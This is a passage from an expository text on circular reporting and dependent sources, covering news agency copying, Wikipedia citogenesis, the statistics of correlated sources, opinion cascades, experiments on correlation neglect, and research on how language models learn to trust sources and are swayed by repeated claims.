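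A news agency's mistake can reach many newspapers at once. In November 2022 the Associated Press, citing one unnamed US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. Outlets around the world repeated the story. Ukraine had most likely fired the missile while defending itself against a Russian attack, and the Associated Press issued a correction the next day.

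Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University measured how much British journalism depends on agency stories and press releases in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008). They collected 2,207 domestic news items from *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail*, and 402 broadcast items, all from two weeks in 2006. They looked for agency stories and press releases on the same subjects and judged how much of each item came from them.

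About 60% of the newspaper items came wholly or mainly from agency copy or public relations material, and only 12% showed no sign of either. Agency copy made up all or most of 49% of items, yet newspapers credited an agency in only about 1%. At least 19% came wholly or mainly from public relations material, a category that overlaps with agency copy because agencies also use press releases. A company's claim can therefore pass through an agency and appear in five newspapers as if five reporters had looked into it.

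The study covered only two weeks of domestic news from a handful of national news organizations, so its figures may not apply to foreign reporting or local papers. The researchers could detect copying only when they found the original material, and they probably missed some press releases, so their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

Researchers have since used software to compare far more articles. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud studied the online output of French news media in 2013. They found that a quarter of stories appeared on another outlet's site within four minutes, which leaves no time for independent reporting. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that only about a third of the content was original. Metales and colleagues' later count suggests less copying, but it covered only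 near-copies of whole articles. The figures from the three studies do not show a trend, because each group measured something different.

Newspapers have good reasons to print news agency copy. A small newspaper cannot send reporters to every court, election and earthquake, and an agency reporter's eyewitness account is better than a guess. Agencies sell to newspapers with opposing politics, so a slanted or careless story is likely to bring complaints, and they can send a correction to all their subscribers. Since a 1933 Florida case, US courts have recognized that newspapers can reasonably rely on agency copy, and in many states a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's story in good faith has a defence against libel claims.

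The problem is mostly the missing credit. If all five newspapers in the reservoir town print the agency's name above their stories, a reader can see that there is only one report and judge it by the agency's record, which may be better than any of the newspapers' own.

### Wikipedia loops

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and editors are supposed to support disputed claims with published sources. In 2011 Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, described how these practices can create a loop he called "citogenesis". Someone adds a claim to Wikipedia without a source, and a hurried writer copies it into an article. Another editor then cites that article on Wikipedia as the source, which gives other writers more reason to believe the claim.

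In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. As a joke, he added that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. On 21 June 2010 *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and *The Daily Telegraph* all used the name or something close to it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The *Express* and *Metro* both put about ten of the animals in Cumbria, so the papers were probably working from the same study or press release. An editor later cited the *Telegraph* story on Wikipedia as evidence for the name, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014. Books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge also used the name.

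Unlike most claims, the claim that people use a nickname can become true through repetition. In 2007 someone wrote on Wikipedia that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". An editor deleted this in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011. The linguist Ben Zimmer traced the term to the 2007 edit. The word now appears in books with this meaning, but there is still no evidence for the claim about northern Canada.

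Wikipedia's policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia, websites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. Editors can check for such sources by searching an article's history, which records every change and its date. If a phrase appeared on Wikipedia in 2008 and the earliest outside source dates from 2010, they have good reason to suspect that the source took it from Wikipedia. They then look for a source that predates the edit or is clearly based on independent research. Editors also keep a public list of known cases of circular reporting and can leave a notice on an article's discussion page when an outside publication has copied from it.

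This record gives Wikipedia's editors an advantage over newspaper readers and most intelligence analysts, who can rarely see when a claim first entered circulation. But the dates cannot prove copying, since there may be an older printed source that nobody has found. Writers who use Wikipedia often don't mention it, so an editor may accept their article as an independent source.

Even a known error can be hard to remove. In 2009 someone gave 1991 on Wikipedia as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a popular digital watch, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly heard that the year was 1989, but Wikipedia's editors normally consider the BBC reliable, and its article helped keep the wrong year in place. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported on the mistake in 2019 and gave them a news story to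 cite.

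## What several dependent sources are worth

Few sources are either exact copies or completely independent. Suppose ten residents of the reservoir town each test their own sample of water, but all use the same brand of kit. If the kit reads too high in cold water, all ten readings will be too high. Together they are worth more than one reading but less than ten independent ones.

### The effective number of sources

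Treat each reading as the true lead level plus an error. The variance, which is the average squared size of the error, is v for every source. The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors of any two sources move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of k readings then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

The average of n independent readings has an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be equally informative:

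n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, their combined worth approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no number of sources correlated at 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones.

| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
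| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Limit | None | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Even a weak correlation between sources matters when there are many of them. Survey statisticians correct for the same effect when they interview groups of neighbours, who tend to resemble one another.

The formula is exact if the sources' errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same variance for every source and the same correlation for every pair. Better sources deserve more weight than a plain average gives them. For yes-or-no claims the formula is only a rough guide, because two groups of three or more sources can have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members are wrong at once.

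The correlation used to measure dependence must be between the sources' errors, because accurate sources agree simply by being right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer five out of six of the same questions correctly must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

### Many readings of one document

Sources often have correlated errors because they share an evidence root. Suppose a laboratory tests the water once, with some error, and ten reporters read the result off a blurred graph. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, analyses cases of this kind. If the laboratory's error has variance σ² and each reporter's reading error has variance ν², the average of m reports has an error variance of

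σ² + ν²/m

More readers reduce the second term but not the first, because rereading the graph cannot remove the laboratory's error. The correlation between any two reports is σ²/(σ² + ν²). If the two kinds of error are equally large, the correlation is 0.5 and ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth 2, the same as one report from someone who read the graph without error.

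Several reports from one root can be worth more than a single report if people read the root separately, because one reader of a long document may notice a page that an earlier reader missed. Perfect copies have no reading error of their own, so they count as one report.

If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the graph has a confusing scale, the ceiling is lower. When their reading errors have correlation γ, the error variance cannot fall below σ² + γν².

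Bara also gives a more general limit that does not require bell curves. Reports drawn only from a fixed body of evidence cannot contain more information about the truth than that evidence does, where information means the average reduction in uncertainty about the truth. The reports depend on the truth only through the evidence, so someone who already has the evidence learns nothing more about the truth by reading them. The evidence and the reports together therefore contain exactly as much information as the evidence alone, and the reports by themselves cannot contain more than the two together.

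Bara calls this "no-minting". It follows from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, and applies only if the reports have no other source. For example, a language model that summarizes the laboratory's document may correct a figure using its training data, which would then be a second root.

### Why the reports alone are not enough

A reader who wants to use the effective-number formula has to know the correlation. Bara proves that the reports cannot always supply it.

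Suppose two sources report that the lead is above the legal limit. Each is right 70% of the time, and the reader starts at even odds. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the sources are independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. The reader sees the same two reports either way, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases. In at least one case, that probability will be off by at least 0.072, half the difference between 0.70 and 0.845.

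A reader can still do well on average if they know how common copying is. If half of all such pairs are copies, the best estimate is about 0.753. This is a little below the midpoint of 0.70 and 0.845 because copies always agree, while independent sources of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so agreement is evidence of copying as well as of truth. Real reports also contain clues that the proof leaves out, such as the repeated misprints in physics references and the wrong weekday in the Niger papers.

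The proof rules out a rule that is right in every case. Such a rule would need information from outside the reports, such as their provenance. Even a complete record of who used which document would not be enough, as Bara acknowledges, because sources with separate roots may share a cause that nobody recorded. People who gain influence by looking independent also have a reason to falsify the record.

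### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to do some arithmetic to estimate the total. Bara also shifted each memo's figures away from the company's true revenue by a random amount. Each of the model's reports therefore contained the memo's error and often another from the model's reading.

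A program combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95 times in 100. It treated the reports as independent. Across 300 companies, the intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Each added report narrowed the interval but hardly improved the estimate. With 32 reports, the typical error was about 5.5 times the uncertainty the program calculated.

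Having many reports did not make the program's intervals less reliable when each report had its own memo. Bara fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. The intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16, the same as a method that accounted for shared memos.

The second method, which used the shared-root formula, did much better on repeated reports, but its coverage still fell as low as 85% because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. Using a separate set of 100 companies, Bara estimated the correlation between the model's reading errors at 0.719. With the memo's own error added, any two reports on one memo had a correlation of about 0.81, so 32 of them were worth about 1.2 independent reports. The measured error variances match this closely, at 9,177 for one report and 7,510 for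 the average of 32, a ratio of 1.2.

Correcting for these shared mistakes brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler one fail, so the evidence for it is a little weaker, although its settings came from the separate companies.

In another test, a program estimated how many sources lay behind four reports by grouping those with similar wording. Bara replaced the model's explanations with stock text in either similar or varied vocabulary. Varying the vocabulary raised the program's count by 1.4 sources on average, while increasing the true number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.04. But Bara's replacement text was unrelated to the memos, so no method that looked only at the wording could have succeeded. The test illustrates the proof but does not measure how often wording misleads people in practice. All of these experiments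 used one small model and one artificial kind of document.

### Opinions that come back

People can lose independence just by talking to one another. In a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's opinion is a number, which they repeatedly replace with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to.

Suppose four residents test the water separately, with equally good kits. Ann finds 20 micrograms of lead per litre and the other three each find 12. The legal limit is 15. Ann averages all four opinions equally, including her own. The others do not know one another, so each averages their own opinion with Ann's.

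| | Own test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 14 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Each of the others | 12 | 16 | 15 | 15.3 | 15.2 |

After one round, Ann has the best possible estimate, 14, which is the plain average of the four tests. If she told the others and they stopped there, everyone would have that estimate. But in the next round she hears three opinions that already include her own 20, and she averages them in as if they were new. The group settles on 15.2 and concludes that the water is over the limit, although nobody has done another test.

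Ann's test ends up with a weight of 0.4 and each of the others with 0.2. These weights obey the PageRank formula with the parameter *a* set to 1, as Pinski and Narin's journal scores did, because people have more influence when influential people listen to them. The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel use the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to adjust for repetition. In their model, as Bara summarizes it, repeated communication can give people influence unrelated to their accuracy.

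Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when a large crowd of this kind still reaches the truth. The crowd's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' starting estimates. If those estimates are independent and unbiased, the final opinion approaches the truth as the crowd grows only if the largest weight shrinks towards zero. The errors then cancel out, but if one person keeps a fixed weight, that person's error never disappears.

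Ann's crowd fails this condition. If she talks to a million people who talk only to her, her weight is still about a third, so the whole crowd is worth no more than nine independent tests. Meeting the condition would not be enough if everyone had started from the same news agency's figure, because their errors would not be independent.

### Information cascades

Repetition can mislead people even when nobody counts the same evidence twice. Greenberg suggested that specialists in muscle disease may have been in an information cascade. Cascades can form when people speak in turn and each hears what earlier speakers said but not why. Suppose newspaper columnists announce one after another whether they think the water is unsafe, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two both say it is unsafe, the third should say so too, even if her own hint points the other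 way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the agreement keeps growing even though her column and the later ones add no evidence.

A thousand matching columns then provide only as much evidence as two hints, so the probability that the crowd is right is 0.845. If the first two columnists disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. Either way, about 15% of these crowds end up unanimously or almost unanimously wrong. If the columnists had published their hints instead of their conclusions, a crowd of a thousand would almost never be wrong.

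Listeners may be able to spot some cascades. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025) report in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* that people recognize them by considering who spoke first and who had higher status.

### How people judge repeated information

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested double counting by asking people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a hidden number and paying them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased guess. One group saw all four guesses, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other guesses, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the original guesses (2 × 10.5 − 12 is 9, for example). But anyone in that group who averaged the four numbers they saw counted the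 12 too heavily and got 9.88.

The median answers were 8 in the group that saw the separate guesses and 9.1 in the other. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten problems, always in the direction expected from double counting. Participants had passed a quiz on how the computers worked, so they knew the numbers overlapped. The mistake cost them about €2.70 each, nearly half of the average payment for accuracy. Tripling the stakes made them spend longer on the problems but did not improve their answers.

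In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it almost completely. The main difficulty was noticing the problem. The mistake vanished when there were only two computers and two numbers, and returned when the experimenters added more messages from the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. People did much better when they alternated between overlapping and separate guesses, which drew their attention to the difference. Newspaper readers have a harder task than the participants because they have no diagram showing who copied whom.

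Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used news articles instead of numbers. Each of their experiments had 240 American adults. In one, two groups read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it would not. For one group, the four optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for the other, they all cited the same expert. A third group read just one article on each side.

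People who read about four experts were 15 points more confident in the optimistic forecast, on a 100-point scale, than those who read one article on each side. People who read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. They could usually pick out the names of the experts they had read about, so they had not overlooked the repetition. The results were similar when people read essays about a proposed tax policy in Sweden, supposedly written by students who lacked the expertise to check the claims they cited.

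In another version, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Their confidence rose by 20 points for separate experts and 14 for a repeated one. Even for these people the difference was not significant, but the groups were too small to show whether a gap of that size was real.

People did discount repetition when the question was whether a bear had visited a school. Several eyewitnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but several articles citing one eyewitness raised it by only 4. One possible reason is that a witness either saw the bear or did not, whereas readers may doubt that four economists provide much more independent evidence than one. Economists who forecast the same economy usually work from the same official statistics.

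Later studies have found differences between people and situations. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts. Most were equally persuaded whether the people who agreed had reached their views separately or used shared sources, but some gave more weight to separate views. A University of New South Wales team found that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence (UNSW, *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, 2022).

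The difference between repeating one source and citing several is also easier to see with more repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops. Over the first four posts, repeating one expert was about as persuasive as citing four different experts. After that, more posts citing the same expert added nothing, while new experts kept raising confidence. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with posts against the crops. Many people will see a claim four times but never ten, so one repeated source could still persuade them.

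Participants in the experiment on Japan's economy may have had a reason to trust the repeated expert. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that readers may think journalists evaluate their sources, in which case four journalists choosing the same expert amounts to a recommendation. This cannot explain Enke and Zimmermann's results, because the computers in their experiment could not have recommended anyone.

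### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers disagree about how much such a recommendation is worth. Goldman's argument that blind followers add nothing has two premises:

1. When a chemist makes a claim and a reporter repeats it, the repetition adds evidence only if the reporter was more likely to repeat the claim if it was true than if it was false.
2. A blind follower is equally likely to repeat it either way.

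The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey joined Coady in arguing that dependent opinions can add evidence. Her argument, as Barnett sets it out, concerns people who are equals in evidence and reasoning. A reporter who checked the claim, or checked that the chemist was competent, gives readers extra evidence even though the opinion came from the chemist. A reporter who simply repeated the chemist's opinion was irrational, and so was not the chemist's equal. Lackey concludes that readers can ignore such reporters for that reason, without any principle about dependence.

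This argument mostly doesn't affect Goldman's first premise, but it limits how often the second applies. For example, suppose the chemist is right 70% of the time, so the claim has a probability of 0.70 before the reporter repeats it.

| What the reporter does | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Probability after the reporter agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
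| Rolls a die and contradicts the chemist on a six | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.70 |
| Checks the claim and catches half of all errors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Repeats only chemists who seem competent | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Does a separate test that is right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.845 |

For the fourth row, suppose that half of all chemists are right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The reporter can tell which kind a chemist is in four cases out of five, and never looks at the water. The claim still becomes more probable when the reporter repeats it, because a chemist who is right is more likely to be competent. Coady and Lackey are therefore correct that a dependent opinion can add evidence, and Goldman's condition explains why.

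The reporter's judgment that the chemist is competent counts as evidence only once, like the followers' choice of guru. Barnett notes that readers who already know of this judgment should trust the chemist more even if the reporter never repeats the claim.

Lackey's treatment of parrots is less convincing. As Barnett points out, a reporter who always copies a reliable chemist is right as often as the chemist, so unreliability cannot explain why the copy adds nothing. In another of Barnett's examples, nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an observer should think male and female equally likely. The millions count as one source because they share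 a method, so some principle about dependence is necessary.

Barnett's principle is that an opinion adds nothing if a reader could have predicted it with certainty from opinions already known. The reporter with the die is a problem for this principle because nobody can predict the roll, so Barnett treats the die as a second, useless source. Goldman's condition handles the case without this addition, because the die has nothing to do with the water. It is the better test to apply to a citer, but it is harder to use because it requires judging what the citer would have done if the claim had been false.

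Most citers probably fall between the parrot and the careful checker, and the copied misprints suggest that many are closer to the parrot. Readers also rarely hear about citers who checked a claim and dropped it. Suppose twenty reporters separately check a false claim, and each has an even chance of catching the error. About ten will drop the story and ten will print it. A reader who knows that each of the ten checked it would calculate odds of more than 2,000 to 1 that it is true. But all twenty would have printed the story if it were true, so a reader who also knew that ten had dropped it would know it was false.

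## How language models come to rate sources

A language model finishes training with something like opinions about sources. Asked whether a newspaper or an anonymous social media account is more credible, most models pick the newspaper, although nobody wrote that rule into them. One account of where the judgement comes from has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a model knows about a source comes from text.
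2. That text records who mentions the source, which other sources they mention with it, and how approvingly.
3. Nothing in training checks whether people made those mentions separately.
4. So a model may rate a source highly because many people repeated one another about it.

Nearly everything a language model learns about sources comes from text. It has never met a reporter or tested a water supply. After the main training, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, but the raters' ideas about good sources come largely from reading too. A user can also put a source's track record in the prompt. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that models can use a history of past exchanges to adjust their trust in other models.

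A language model has an advantage over PageRank, which ignores the words around a link. A model learns from those words, so "the site's invented story" and "the site's careful reporting" can affect it differently. It also learns from co-citation, where sources are cited together. Kleinberg's method grouped Toyota and Ford with Honda because the same pages linked to all three. Similarly, a language model has to learn which names appear together in order to predict text. If hundreds of pages credit a story to "Reuters, the Associated Press and the Reservoir Herald", a model will probably come to treat the Herald rather like the two agencies, even if no page discusses the Herald's accuracy.

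As for the third premise, training adjusts the model to predict each passage a little better. A thousand pages praising the Herald produce a thousand adjustments, even if one publicist wrote them all. Developers usually delete near-identical pages before training, which removes plain reprints but leaves rewritten ones. A model might still learn something about copying, because its training text includes corrections, agency credit lines and articles about link farms. The argument shows that there is a risk, but experiments are needed to measure it.

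### Which pages a model learns from

Links influence a model before its training begins. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects copies of web pages, as one of the most important sources of training text. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) reports that 64% of the 47 language models the Mozilla Foundation examined in 2024 had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's collection.

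Common Crawl cannot collect every page, so it sets a sample size for each domain. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained in Allison's mailing-list thread *URL seeds?* (2024) that this size depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality. To a site's harmonic centrality, each other site adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the site being scored. In the four-page web about the reservoir, all three other pages link to the water company, so it scores 3. The newspaper can be reached in one link from the water company and in two from each of the other pages, so it scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 2. The blog scores zero because no page links to it.

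Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate than PageRank, and the arithmetic supports that. Suppose that each of 100 million sites can reach a famous site in three links, which gives the famous site a score of about 33 million. A farm of 1,000 fake sites adds only 1,000 to its target's score. But a single bought or hacked link from the famous site puts a new site four links from all 100 million and gives it a score of about 25 million.

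Higher-ranked sites have more of their pages collected, but developers typically discard over 90% of the raw pages before training. Burns calls over-representation in training text only a "possible contributor" to how often models cite Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, and thinks genuine authority is more likely the main cause. Search rank may also affect citations. In preliminary figures that Burns quotes, AI systems cited the page ranked first on Google about 46% to 48% of the time and the page ranked tenth about 20% of the time. This is a correlation, and better pages may both rank higher and deserve more citations.

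Researchers have also tried choosing training text by its position in the web of links. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, scored 13.9 million sites by how often they lie on the shortest paths between other sites. They trained small models on different mixtures of text from central and peripheral sites and tested the models on 23 kinds of task.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
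| Chosen at random | 39.8% |
| Half from the most central sites, half from the least | 41.4% |
| Chosen by link position and a separate quality score | 43.8% |

Training on text from central, well-linked sites helped with symbolic reasoning, while text from peripheral sites helped with science and factual knowledge. Choosing pages by a score closely related to PageRank gave no improvement. The tasks measured general ability, so the results don't show whether a model trained on central sites also treats them as more reliable.

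### Site names as labels

Training text often has no label saying where it appeared. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models also seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training. They therefore get little practice at comparing sources.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it off for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

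When Gao and colleagues replaced every site's name with a random string, the model did exactly as well, with an average score of 56.7 either way. A random string has no reputation and shows only which documents belong together. The model could still learn that documents with a particular string tend to be dependable, so the result does not rule out that it learned which sites to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give useful sources more weight, or that it may have organized the text better without learning which sources were good.

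Site names also affected the finished model's answers. It got 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions right when they followed the address of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, 60.9% when they followed the address of a trivia site, and 54.7% with no address. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, could raise its scores. The model was responding to the sort of site a name suggests, so someone could exploit this by making up a trustworthy-sounding name. But the effect may have more to do with style than trust, since text that follows a 4chan address is less likely to be a straight answer to a question.

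Another experiment on web addresses, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that both the site's name and the rest of the address improved a model. The name usually indicates format and quality, and the rest indicates the topic. An address mixes all three, so labelling text with it is a poor way to test whether models learn how reliable a source is.

### Learning to trust a tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided that difficulty in a 2023 experiment by using meaningless labels. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024) describes how they gave random aliases to many of the famous people a model already knew about, then trained the model in two stages.

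In the first stage the model saw questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions of whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two random six-letter tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the second tag never matched, so an alias defined as Socrates might come with answers about someone who lived in Britain.

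In the second stage the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the first tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with fresh random tags and aliases.

They also made the tags less reliable. When the tags were no better than chance, the model ignored them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned a wrong definition with the good tag more readily than a correct one with the bad tag. This is a small-scale example of authority laundering, since the wrong definition benefited from the record of the correct definitions that shared its tag.

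When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the good tag. They could not explain this. The model may have learned mainly to discount the bad tag rather than to trust the good one.

Later work has extended the idea without settling it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that putting a fixed marker before useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. Documents counted as useful based on how many others covered the same subject, so repetition alone can make a marker effective. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the tag result as a model inferring a source's reliability from earlier training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and left the test on real training text to others. Their experiment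 with site names came closest to that test, but it could not separate trust from grouping.

Later stages of training can also blur the difference between sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave a small model an artificial task with hints from a strong source and a weak one. They rewarded it equally for following either source, and afterwards it responded substantially to the weak source's hints even when they contained no information.

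### Agreement and correctness

In the tag experiment, a definition counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. The answers happened to be true of Cleopatra. If the researchers had written false answers that matched the second tag's definitions, the model would have learned to rely on the second tag instead.

This matters when much of the text is copied. Suppose a news agency is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims, and nearly all the pages on those claims repeat its answers. One site copies the agency, while another does its own tests and is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the agency's.

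| Site | Agrees with most pages | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the agency | 100% | 90% |
| Does its own tests | 86% | 95% |

The second site agrees with the agency when both are right (0.9 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.05), which is 86% of the time. A model that learned reliability from agreement would trust the copier more and rate the more accurate second site lower, partly because that site sometimes corrected the agency.

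Agreement with other text is still a good sign of reliability when that text comes from many separate observations, as it does for the date of a solar eclipse or the capital of France, but a poor one when the text traces back to only a few. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support" from widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model. The model's judgement of sources could then get worse even though its learning worked as intended.

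### Governments, newspapers and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources language models favour. They invented people, buildings and events, so that no model could already know the answers, and wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about them, such as two different birth dates. They credited each fact to a made-up source, then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability that a model gave to each answer.

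All 13 open models in the study favoured a fact with a named source over one without. Taken together, they ranked government bodies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had a weak effect.

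Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Nothing in the prompt settled the conflict, so this was the sensible choice, but most models gave it a low probability.

A model's answers about whom it trusts did not reliably predict what it would do. In 139 of 195 comparisons, asking directly produced a stronger preference in the same direction as its behavior, but in 38 the preference reversed.

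This ranking is a reasonable starting point, since an official register is usually more reliable about a birth date than a stranger is, but it doesn't suit every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and most people would agree with them.

The models' preference for government sources was fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media accounts, which the models favoured least, and varied how the accounts' claim appeared.

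| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Once, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points |
| Twice, both times from the same account | 30.0 points |
| Twice, from two different accounts | 33.9 points |

When a claim was printed twice, every model favoured it over the government's claim, even when both copies came from one account. Adding a second account made little difference. A careful reader would ignore a second copy from the same account but give some weight to a second account, which might have its own information. The claims appeared in identical tables, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text. Experiments on copied articles test the same weakness under harder conditions, since the wording varies.

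Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on the same conflicts with and without a repeated table. They trained it to give, in both cases, the answer the original model had given without the repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used governments and social media accounts.

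Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in the comparison between government sources and unattributed claims. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources. Between government and social media sources, the cut was 78.3%.

These are large improvements for a method that needs few resources, but they come from one small model choosing between two answers. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in such a simple setting. The training also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, good or bad. It teaches the model to disregard repetition, but not to work out whether two matching reports come from separate tests of the water.

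### Trusting the sound of evidence

How a source presents its evidence can also give its claim more influence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a simulated workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps, and one disagreed with the rest. The researchers varied how that source supported its figure and measured how far each model's own estimate moved towards the figure.

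Some versions contained impossible statistics. In one, a survey of 2,400 customers supposedly gave a 95% interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. If half the customers stay, chance alone would make the interval about four points wide. Every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when shown this claim by itself and asked to review the statistics.

In the chat, adding valid statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the source's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Models that wrote out their reasoning questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. Even when it questioned the interval, Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed the source 65% of the time. However, technical jargon that did not suit the subject gave a source almost no influence.

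*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* mentions that Learn2Discern, a 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. Pradhan and Goley's result resembles the second failure, because the models could spot the bad statistics but mostly did not act on what they found.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact checks to make. They concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism, but by their figures two models became somewhat more selective. On a scale where 1 means adopting the dissenting source's estimate, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by 0.04. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. Both models needed the help of someone who already knew what was wrong. Other models relied on both kinds of statistics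 more with the checklist than without it.

### Recommending famous papers

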